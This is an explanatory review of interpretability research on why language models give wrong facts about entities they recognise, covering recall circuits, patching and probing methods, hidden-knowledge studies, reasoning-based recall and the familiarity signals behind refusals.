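# Why language models give wrong facts about entities they know

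## How does a language model recall a fact about a named entity?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training on large amounts of text stores many facts about people, places, films and companies in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The parameters contain no table for looking up facts. When a prompt names a person, the model has to reconstruct a fact about them through a series of calculations, which can produce a wrong answer even when the model has plenty of correct information about that person.

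Researchers call a fluent but false statement from a model a hallucination. The word covers several failures with different causes. In one, wrong-attribute recall, the model recognises the entity but states a false fact about it. For example, a model that has learned a lot about Barack Obama might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu".

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* to show how such an error can arise. Obama's name often appears near Chicago's in training text, so the model learns a strong link between the two. That link helps with some questions about Obama but can produce the wrong birthplace. The example is an illustration, not an experimental result. Their tests cover fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, and leave out places because a correct answer could name a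 city, a state or a country.

A fact of this kind has a subject (Barack Obama), a relation (place of birth) and an attribute (Honolulu). In the Chicago error, the prompt makes the subject and relation clear, and only the attribute is wrong. Chicago is connected to Obama, but by a different relation.

That makes the error different from a guess about an unknown person. In another example from Cheang and colleagues, a model with no information about anyone named Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". The wording of the prompt calls for a city, Portland is a plausible one, and the name has very little effect on the answer.

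Bad training data cause another kind of error. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) lists flawed sources and outdated knowledge among the causes of hallucination, along with questions on which the model has no information. If most of the training text had said Obama was born in Chicago, a model that answered "Chicago" would be accurately recalling a false claim, and the fix would be to correct the data.

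These errors look alike in the output because the model states them all with the same confidence. The categories can also overlap. A model may have plenty of information about a politician's career but none about the politician's mother, so any name it gives for her is a guess, even though the politician is familiar. This still counts as wrong-attribute recall, although the false name did not displace a correct one. To tell such cases apart, researchers have to examine the model's internal computation.

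### The parts of a model that matter for recall

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The division varies from model to model: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises that vector step by step. The vector at a given layer and token position is an activation. The series of activations at one position, from the bottom of the stack to the top, is the residual stream at that position, a running state to which every layer makes an addition. In symbols, with x for the activation at position i after layer ℓ:

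x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here a is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and m is the contribution of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each position it can read from and uses these weights to add transformed copies of their information to the current position. An MLP processes each position separately. One common view treats the MLP as a memory that adds certain content when the incoming activation contains a certain pattern.

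Attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so in the Obama sentence, nothing from "was born in the city of" can reach the position of "Obama". The activations there are the same whether the sentence goes on to give a birthplace or a spouse. The choice between Honolulu and Chicago must therefore happen at a later position.

When a prompt mentions "Obama" and ends with the token "of", the model predicts the next token from the activation at "of". After the final layer, it converts that activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token comes from this distribution. Recall therefore depends on moving the right information from the position of "Obama" to the position of "of".

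### The three-step account

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how two models recall facts: GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). They used about 1,200 factual prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", keeping only prompts that the model completed correctly. Their main method was to block attention from the last position to certain earlier positions over a run of neighbouring layers, and measure how far the probability of the answer fell. A large fall means that, at those layers, the last position receives information it needs for the answer from those earlier positions.

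Two such routes appeared. Blocking the route from the words that express the relation cut the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 per cent. Blocking the route from the subject cut it by up to 60 per cent, and this effect occurred in higher layers. So the last position receives information about the relation before it receives the relevant information from the subject. Further experiments examined what happens before and after these transfers, and led to a three-step account.

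The first step is enrichment, in which the early layers add many facts about the subject to the activation at the last token of its name, "Obama" in the example. Geva and colleagues converted the activation at that position into vocabulary tokens, as the model does after its last layer, and counted how many of the top 50 also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the middle and upper layers, nearly half did. For the footballer Joe Montana, GPT-J's activation yielded "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired", among others. The share was much lower for the token vectors before any layer had acted on them. Most of the added information comes from the MLPs. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88 per cent, compared with less than 30 per cent for attention. The activation at "Obama" should therefore come to hold information about Hawaii,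 Chicago, the presidency and much else at the same time.

Meanwhile, the relation reaches the last position, and the activation at "of" comes to represent a request for a city of birth early on. When the researchers replaced later-layer versions of the relation words with early-layer ones, this affected recall less than doing the same to the subject, which suggests that the relation needs less processing.

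In the final step, extraction, attention heads at the last position in the upper layers read the enriched subject, pick out the attribute that fits the relation, and add it to the residual stream at "of". The combined attention output of at least one layer had the model's eventual answer as its top token for 68 per cent of prompts in GPT-2 and 77 per cent in GPT-J. For MLP outputs, the figures were 31 and 41 per cent. The attribute ranked, on average, about thousandth among all tokens in the enriched subject, but it ranked first in the attention output. Extraction therefore involves selecting the attribute from many candidates, which is why it matters so much for errors like Chicago.

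Attention heads also store some of the knowledge. In 30 per cent of the extraction events in GPT-2, and 39 per cent in GPT-J, the weights of some head linked a token of the subject's name directly to the attribute. A few heads hold hundreds of such pairs. One in GPT-2 links "Hawai" to "Honolulu", and another links "Illinois" to "Chicago". Neither pair involves Obama, and this way of reading a head's weights is approximate, but the pairs suggest how a subject with ties to both states could lead a model to either city.

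Cheang and colleagues describe the same process using Obama as the subject, but divide it slightly differently. Early layers enrich the subject's representation, attention in the middle layers carries subject information to the last position, and upper layers extract "Honolulu" from that information. Geva and colleagues treat moving the information and extracting the answer as a single step, and they make the relation's arrival at the last position a separate step. In both accounts, facts gather at the subject's last token, and the requested fact must then reach the end of the prompt.

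Other models show a similar pattern. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sports 1,500 athletes play. They found that the first two layers combine the parts of the name, the MLPs in the next five layers look up the athlete, and attention heads in later layers extract the sport. The model has to combine the parts because the last token alone seldom identifies anyone ("Obama" could be Barack or Michelle). The team also gave the model bare names without a question. They could still read the sport at the last name token with only a small loss of accuracy, so the model looks up such facts whether or not the prompt calls for them. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar arrangement in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 for films, cities, songs and basketball players.

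Geva and colleagues examined only successful recall, and the Pythia study kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above one half, so neither shows how a model reaches a wrong answer such as "Chicago". Even successful recall sometimes works differently, since nearly a third of GPT-2's correct answers involved no attention output of the kind described. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) complicate the account of enrichment, finding that it is spread over several layers with backup routes. Most later research still frames its questions in terms of the 2023 account.

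### Tools for looking inside

Most studies of recall use a few methods, each of which supports a different kind of conclusion. Nearly all of these methods require access to a model's internal activity, which outside researchers have only for models with public weights. The evidence on circuits therefore comes mostly from open models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. The main exception is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which its developer, Anthropic, studied.

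Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run and checks whether the answer changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes a sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome", but switches to "Paris" after they insert the activation at "Tower" from a matching sentence about the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the swap matters. Researchers can find activations sufficient to restore the right answer by copying from a run that gives it into one that does not, and activations necessary to maintain it by copying the other way.

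The choice of prompts also limits what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of", which isolates the parts of a model that determine which attribute it recalls. To study the Chicago error, one could similarly compare a sentence about Obama's birth with one about his work. If swapping a component has no effect, that is weak evidence that the component plays no part, because other components sometimes make up for most of the loss.

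Cheang and colleagues used attention blocking, the main method of Geva and colleagues, to sort errors by how they arise. They prevented the model from attending to the subject's tokens and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. If the change for a false answer was larger than the average for correct answers, they labeled the answer an associated hallucination, one that depends strongly on what the model has learned about the subject. They labeled the other false answers unassociated hallucinations. On 12,293 questions, LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

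These labels do not match wrong-attribute recall exactly, because they record how much an answer depends on the subject. A model can recognise a person and still produce an answer that hardly depends on who the person is. The threshold is also strict. Because it is an average, some correct answers fall below it.

Patching and blocking work on whole activations, which mix many kinds of information. Single neurons are little better as units of study, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

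x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction d is a feature, each a is that feature's strength on the current input (zero for most features), and b is a constant. Many features have a meaning that people can name. For example, Ferrando and colleagues found some features that respond to names the model has information about and others that respond to names it has no information about.

Steering tests whether a feature affects the model's output. The researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction, d, to the residual stream, x, so that x becomes x + αd, and checks whether the model's answers change. Ferrando and colleagues set α to roughly twice the magnitude of the residual stream, which is a very large intervention. A changed answer at that strength shows that the feature can influence the output, but not how much it does so in an ordinary run.

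An attribution graph shows how features influence one another as a model produces a particular answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku using a replacement model, which imitates the original but has 30 million features in place of its MLP neurons. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which promoted "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones in the original model, the answer became "Sacramento".

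Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so a graph cannot show why a head read from one position rather than another, which is an important part of extraction.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property from activations. The simplest form multiplies an activation by a set of learned weights, adds a constant and converts the result into a prediction. Google DeepMind's team used one to read an athlete's sport from the last token of the name, and reached about 90 per cent accuracy by layer 6. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, high accuracy means that the property is decodable from the activations. Determining whether the model uses that information requires patching or steering.

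Probes can also detect errors by scoring how likely an answer is to be false. The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With 200 errors and 200 correct answers there are 40,000 pairs, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 gives the error the higher score in 36,000 of them. AUROC doesn't account for how common errors are, so if only one answer in a hundred is false, the same detector can still flag many more correct answers than wrong ones.

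## Does the model hold the right fact when it gives a wrong one?

A model that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace may have Honolulu stored but fail to produce it, or it may never have learned the birthplace. If it lacks the fact, it needs more training data, a source to consult, or a way to recognise that it should not answer. If it has the fact, it may need only a better prompt or training that helps it use what it already has. Associated hallucinations can occur in either case, so knowing that the answer depends on the subject does not establish whether the model has the right fact.

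Researchers have to use indirect evidence to infer whether a model has stored a fact. The model may give the right answer to a different prompt, at least once in many attempts, or when it sees the passage from which it probably learned the fact. A probe may also rate the right answer above the wrong ones, even if the model never produces it. These tests give different results for which facts are missing and which are merely hard to reach, so a figure for "errors despite knowledge" means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

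### Errors on questions the model can answer

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) introduced two labels that later work has kept, HK− for hallucinations by a model that lacks the knowledge to answer correctly and HK+ for hallucinations by a model that has it. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extended the method and added measures of confidence. Both papers test Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two large sets of general-knowledge questions with short answers.

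The researchers collect six answers to each question, one by always choosing the most probable token and five with some randomness. The prompt contains three solved examples, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. The researchers conclude that the model has the fact if all six answers match, and label the error HK− if none do. On TriviaQA, the models got all six right on about two-thirds of the questions and none right on about 30 per cent. On Natural Questions, the figures were about a third and 62 per cent. The researchers set aside the questions that fell in between, which made up fewer than 6 per cent.

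They then ask the model the questions it answered correctly six times again, under different prompts. Some of these prompts ask for accuracy. Others are written in the voice of a particular kind of person, such as a hesitant user. One contains deliberate spelling mistakes and describes two students, Alice and Bob, who need only half marks to pass a test. *HACK* also includes a "realistic" group of prompts that imitate ordinary requests for help. A wrong answer at this stage is classed as HK+. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox under a prompt that asked for truthful and accurate answers. Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

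Such switches were uncommon. In *HACK* they affected 4 to 6 per cent of the questions that a model had answered reliably on TriviaQA, and 7 to 14 per cent on Natural Questions. The 2024 paper gives a range of 4 to 24 per cent, but the higher figures come from a harsher condition in which three false question-and-answer pairs precede the question. These results don't show that asking for truth causes errors, because the new prompts differ in wording and also contain one solved example instead of three.

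The errors also vary widely between models. Simhi and colleagues compared the HK+ errors of pairs of models on questions that both could answer. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the overlap was only 0.09 to 0.16, compared with 0.29 to 0.47 for a single model under two kinds of prompt. The difficulty of a question is therefore only part of the explanation, and one model's errors don't predict another's well.

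To check that the two labels mark different kinds of error, the researchers used steering. Steering adds no facts, so it should help mainly where the right answer is already in the model. They averaged the activations at the last token of the answer, separately for correct and false answers, and used the difference between the averages to steer 48 attention heads. On TriviaQA, this corrected between 13.4 and 21.2 per cent of HK+ errors, depending on the model and prompt, and between 4.7 and 7.5 per cent of HK− errors. (The paper's text puts the maximum for HK+ at 22 per cent.) In the 2024 paper, Simhi and colleagues had found a larger contrast with a simpler method, adding an instruction to answer factually whatever problems the text contained. This corrected 9 to 51 per cent of HK+ errors and no more than about 3 per cent of HK− errors.

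Both results support the distinction, though less strongly than they appear to. HK+ questions are by definition ones the model answered correctly under a similar prompt, so many changes to the conditions would bring back some of the right answers. Steering also failed to correct at least about four-fifths of these errors, even though the model had given the right answer six times out of six shortly before.

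The HK− label is the weaker of the two. It rests on six short answers generated with little randomness, so a fact that the model stores but seldom produces would be labeled HK−. Some of the HK− errors that steering corrected may be facts of this kind. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model may repeat the same guess six times. For example, it could place the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean simply because Java borders that ocean. Still, the different-prompt test seldom leads to a fact being counted as stored when it isn't, and its main weakness is that it can miss many stored facts.

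HK+ errors are useful for tracing, layer by layer, where recall goes wrong, because the same model can also produce a correct run for comparison. In these errors, the model often gives the wrong answer with high confidence, even though it has the right one.

Simhi and colleagues measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from correct ones. Between 9 and 43 per cent of HK+ errors counted as confident, but HK+ errors are themselves a small share of answers. For Mistral on TriviaQA, about 5 per cent of reliably answered questions produced an HK+ error, and about 18 per cent of those errors were confident by first-token probability. Multiplying these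 rates gives roughly one confident error per hundred questions that the model could answer, and the same calculation for Natural Questions gives nearly four. Both estimates are approximate because the two rates come from slightly different sets of prompts.

These confident errors recur across prompts too often to be noise. On Natural Questions, the confident errors under different realistic prompts overlapped by 13 to 41 per cent, compared with 4 to 14 per cent for randomly chosen HK+ errors. The earlier paper *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found a similar range of 10 to 40 per cent, using the Alice and Bob prompt and one in the voice of a child. Training a model to follow instructions seems to make its errors more confident. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned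 version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

Most safeguards also miss confident HK+ errors. In *HACK*, prompting the model to reconsider caught the fewest, and methods that withhold uncertain answers did only somewhat better. Probes did best, especially one that the researchers trained on extra examples of confident errors, which did 1 to 5 per cent better than existing methods.

### Facts that a model never produces

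Asking a model the same question a thousand times instead of six should reveal facts that it rarely states. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tried this with instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because the answers are hard to guess. For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong.

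Repeated sampling is a generous test in one respect. A thousand attempts leave plenty of room for lucky guesses, so a single correct answer among them is weak evidence of storage. Gekhman and colleagues therefore define knowledge by ranking. They pair each correct answer with each incorrect one, score all the answers, and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

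Two correct wordings and three false answers make six pairs. If the correct wording scores higher in five of them, K is about 0.83. K is 1 when every correct wording scores higher than every false answer.

The scores can come from the model's output or from its internal activity. The researchers tried three output scores, which were the probability the model assigns to the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. For the internal score, they trained a linear probe on separate questions to predict, from the model's activations for a question and its answer, whether the answer is correct. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than any output score.

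All three models met this standard. K was on average 40 per cent higher, in relative terms, with the probe than with the output scores, ranging from 14 per cent higher for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 9 per cent of questions, the true answer did not appear once in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every false one when it was added to the list. Sampling would have classed those facts as missing.

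This also limits what more sampling can achieve. Choosing the answer that the probe rated highest improved accuracy by a relative 12 per cent over the model's most probable answer. A further 40 per cent improvement was possible in theory, but only if the right answers had been among those the model produced.

A high rank doesn't show that the model has stored the fact in a form it could later recall, because the probe reads activations from a prompt that already contains the answer. Seeing a novel's title and its author's name together may activate a link that the title alone does not. Recognising the pair in this way is a weaker ability than recalling the author. The probe might even be detecting only whether a name is real. In the 9 per cent of cases, the true answer came from a dataset and its rivals came from the model, so a probe could score better by favouring the names of real authors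 over invented ones.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that a model's internal states carry information about whether its answer is true, but that their probes generalized only between tasks that require similar skills. This suggests that the probes detect several task-specific signals rather than a general marker of truth.

Two papers from 2026 examine how much of the probe's information is really hidden. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but much of this information was also available in the model's output scores, since the difference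 between its scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.89 without a probe. The score for "yes" was always higher, and moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe had almost no advantage, with an AUROC of 0.989 against 0.980 for the output scores.

Carmichael (2026) reports a similar pattern in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*. Across 14 models, controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3 per cent of the signal that probes had picked up.

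Neither result overturns *Inside-Out*. Villuri and colleagues mainly tested logic rather than factual recall, and the 40 per cent gap in *Inside-Out* is already measured against output scores. However, *Inside-Out* defines hidden knowledge as requiring the probe to beat every possible output score, and it tested only three. Villuri and colleagues also found that, when models generate answers freely, ten visible features of the answer's text matched or outperformed a probe. They argue that earlier studies of hidden knowledge did not control for such features. So there is reasonably good evidence that models with 7 to 9 billion parameters hold more facts than they produce, but how many more is uncertain.

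### Facts that a model can give only in context

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use a test that relies only on models' answers, so it also works on commercial models. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They ran it on 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families. The results are behavioural and don't show which circuits produce the answers.

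One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another group, Friends Again. Two tasks test whether the model has stored this fact. In one, the model reads the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name should appear and continues it. In the other, it reads the same text and then answers a question about the bassist's name. Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two are direct questions, where the model must name the bassist given the band, and two are reverse questions, where it must name the band given the bassist. Another four are multiple-choice versions of these recall questions.

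The model answers each question eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are correct:

correct ÷ (correct + incorrect) > 0.5

Refusals and vague answers count as neither passes nor failures, so a failed question normally means the model stated something false. A fact is *encoded* if the model passes at least one of the two storage tasks without thinking, meaning without first generating intermediate text. A fact is *known* if the model passes all four recall questions.

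The results for seven of the models, as percentages of all facts, are as follows.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded, not known even with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97.2 | 73.2 | 12.6 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
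| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models encode 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without thinking, however, they fail to recall 24 to 34 per cent of all the facts even though they encode them (the last two columns together). Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main limit on the accuracy of such models is now recall rather than storage.

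For small models such as Gemma 3 4B, missing knowledge is still the larger problem, since more than half of the facts are not encoded in the model. As Gemma 3 models grow from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they have not encoded falls from 85 to 23 per cent. The share they have encoded but cannot recall, even with thinking, rises from 13 to 32 per cent, because larger models have encoded more facts that they can fail to recall.

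These figures do not conflict with the much lower HK+ rates in *HACK*. *HACK* starts with facts that a model gives every time and measures how often the model then gets them wrong. Many of the facts that WikiProfile counts as encoded but not known would have failed that first test and been placed in the HK− group.

Part of the gap between the shares of facts encoded and known comes from the scoring rules. A fact needs one success in two tasks to count as encoded, but four successes in four to count as known. Under these rules, a model with a 90 per cent chance of passing any question, with or without the passage, and whose failures were independent would encode 99 per cent of the facts and know only 66 per cent. Those figures are fairly close to GPT-5's results, even though this hypothetical model has no particular difficulty with recall. Real failures on the same fact tend to occur together,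 which makes the effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

The same arithmetic affects another of the paper's main findings, about obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most popular fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent from the least popular fifth. It recalled 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts in the first group and 63.3 per cent in the second. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models store rare facts but struggle to recall them. That may well be right, but a modest drop in accuracy on every question would also produce a small gap in encoding and a large one in recall.

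A capable model could also sometimes guess the missing name from the passage, which is typically about 100 words long. The researchers chose facts that a reader should not be able to guess, and the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, encoded only 14 per cent of them, so most passages probably do not make the name easy to guess. Encoding in the strongest models also stayed near its ceiling when the researchers raised the pass mark from 50 to 99 per cent, which makes occasional lucky guesses an unlikely explanation. A larger model could still make better guesses, and make them consistently. The test can also miss a fact that a model knows, if the model learned it from a different text and cannot complete the passage in Wikipedia's wording.

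### How many of these failures are wrong attributes?

WikiProfile counts a fact as known only if the model can answer questions about it in both directions. A model that names Love and Money's bassist but cannot name the band when given the bassist therefore does not "know" the fact, even though it has made no mistake about the band. The larger models failed only the reverse questions for 40 to 50 per cent of the facts they did not "know". They failed in both directions for another 15 to 30 per cent, and only on the direct questions for the rest.

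The direct questions are therefore a better guide to wrong-attribute recall. GPT-5 passed both of them for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, compared with 74 per cent for the reverse questions. It failed at least one direct question for about 17 per cent of encoded facts, or 16 per cent of all facts, which is roughly half the headline figure of 34 per cent. The absence of the passage is a more plausible cause of these failures than the wording of the questions. Wording is unlikely to be the main cause, since 104 statistical comparisons between formal and natural phrasings found no significant difference.

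Even this figure is approximate. WikiProfile classifies a question as direct or reverse by which entity comes first in the Wikipedia text, so a reverse question can still ask about an attribute of the entity it names, such as which band Bobby Paterson formed. Some reverse failures therefore belong in the count, though others clearly do not, such as failures on a question that gives an area in square kilometres and asks which district of Pakistan's Lahore Division has it. Some direct failures may also be guesses about names that the model does not recognise without the passage.

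The reverse questions do add some support for storage. A model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to answer questions that start from B, a weakness called the reversal curse. One explanation is that the model learns the link in one direction only. But when Calderon and colleagues offered four answers to choose from, the reverse questions were easier than the direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The models could recognise the band from the bassist's name even when they could not produce it. As with the *Inside-Out* probe, though, this is evidence only of recognition, and a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

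### What thinking recovers

If a model fails to give a fact, then gives it after generating some intermediate text with no outside help, the fact was probably already in its parameters. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. The rates implied by the table are 64 per cent for GPT-5 and 58 per cent for Gemini-3-Pro. In models that Calderon and colleagues only prompted to reason step by step, the rate was lower, at about 34 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 21 per cent for Gemma 3 27B.

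The researchers considered three explanations for why thinking helps. It might make the answers more varied, so that a right one turns up more often by chance. It might let the model infer the fact from others it has stored, or it might help the model recall the fact directly. More varied answers would not make a model consistently right, yet the models trained to think did become more consistent. Gemma 3 became less consistent, which suggests that more varied answers explain much of its improvement.

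It is harder to tell whether thinking helps a model recall a fact or infer it. Calderon and colleagues favour recall, because thinking recovered only 5 to 20 per cent of facts that were not encoded and the questions require no chain of reasoning. But they acknowledge that a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps with simple factual questions. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which let a user switch reasoning on or off without changing the stored knowledge. They measured the chance of getting at least one correct answer in up to 100 attempts. Reasoning raised this chance for every model on both sets of questions, and nearly doubled it in some cases. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones. So even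 100 attempts without reasoning can miss many facts that the model is able to give.

Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation, regardless of the text's content. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates. When asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model wrongly answered 2019 without the filler and correctly answered 2018 with it, but a single copy of the phrase did not correct the answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and it never matched performance with real reasoning.

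The rest of the benefit comes from the content of the reasoning text. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the same model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the benefit, while meaningless text of similar length recovered much less. They call the effect factual priming. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model first answered "Jitari Malla". When given a list of the earlier kings, it correctly named Birendra. This example is somewhere between recall and inference, because a model that has the first nine kings needs to do little more than continue the sequence.

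Models do not seem to make full use of their ability to recover facts by thinking. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added the words "think step-by-step" to questions for four models that already reason before answering. Recall improved slightly. For GPT-OSS-20B, it rose by 1.1 per cent on TriviaQA and 1.3 per cent on Natural Questions. The cue did not help with mathematics, which suggests that the models already reason well about mathematics but less well when recalling facts. Rates of recovery by thinking may therefore understate how much a model has stored.

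Thinking can also lead a model away from a fact it has, because some of the related facts it generates are false. On EntityQuestions, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered correctly in 71.1 per cent of attempts whose intermediate facts were all correct, but in only 32.2 per cent of those with at least one false fact. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41.4 and 26.4 per cent. Part of the difference arises because harder questions produce more errors in both the intermediate facts and the answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. They estimate that keeping only attempts that include intermediate facts and get them all right would raise accuracy from 56.9 to 59.8 per cent on EntityQuestions and from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified.

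## Why does recognising the entity not prevent a wrong answer?

A model that fails to recall a fact could decline to answer. Developers train many chat models to do this, and those models often decline questions about people they have no information on. These refusals depend on a familiarity signal, which is internal activity that marks a name as one the model has information about. An abstention gate uses this signal to block answers about unfamiliar names and allow answers about familiar ones.

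Barack Obama's name is among the most familiar, so the gate lets the model answer when someone asks for his birthplace. In this account, nothing then checks which city the model gives, so the wrong answer "Chicago" gets through as easily as "Honolulu". Experiments on Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku broadly support the account, but they leave more doubt about whether the gate depends only on the name.

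### Finding the familiarity signal

Ferrando and colleagues (ICLR 2025) looked for the signal in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had the models complete sentences about their attributes. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

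The researchers then recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active at the last token of each name. They gave every feature a separation score:

s = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

A feature active on 90 per cent of known entities and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85 (0.90 minus 0.05). For unknown-entity features, the researchers subtracted the known share from the unknown share. To find general features, they took each feature's lowest score across the four entity types and chose the feature with the highest minimum. They excluded features active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers.

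In the smaller model, the chosen known-entity feature is active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity feature is active on "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity features less often.

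The definition of "known" matters for wrong-attribute recall because the researchers counted an entity as known if the model got two of its attributes right, however many others it got wrong. A politician whose career the model can describe but whose mother it cannot name would therefore count as known. The researchers discarded entities with exactly one right attribute, which fell into neither group. The experiments compare the two ends of a scale and show little about how the signal behaves in between, when a model knows some facts about an entity but not others.

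### What recognition changes

Ferrando and colleagues tested how the known-entity and unknown-entity features affect refusal in the chat version of Gemma 2, which Google had trained to decline some questions. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and steered its activations at the end of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost every time. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights reduced them greatly.

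In one example, the model normally refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player, but made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-entity feature. In another, strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it refuse a question about a famous player. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

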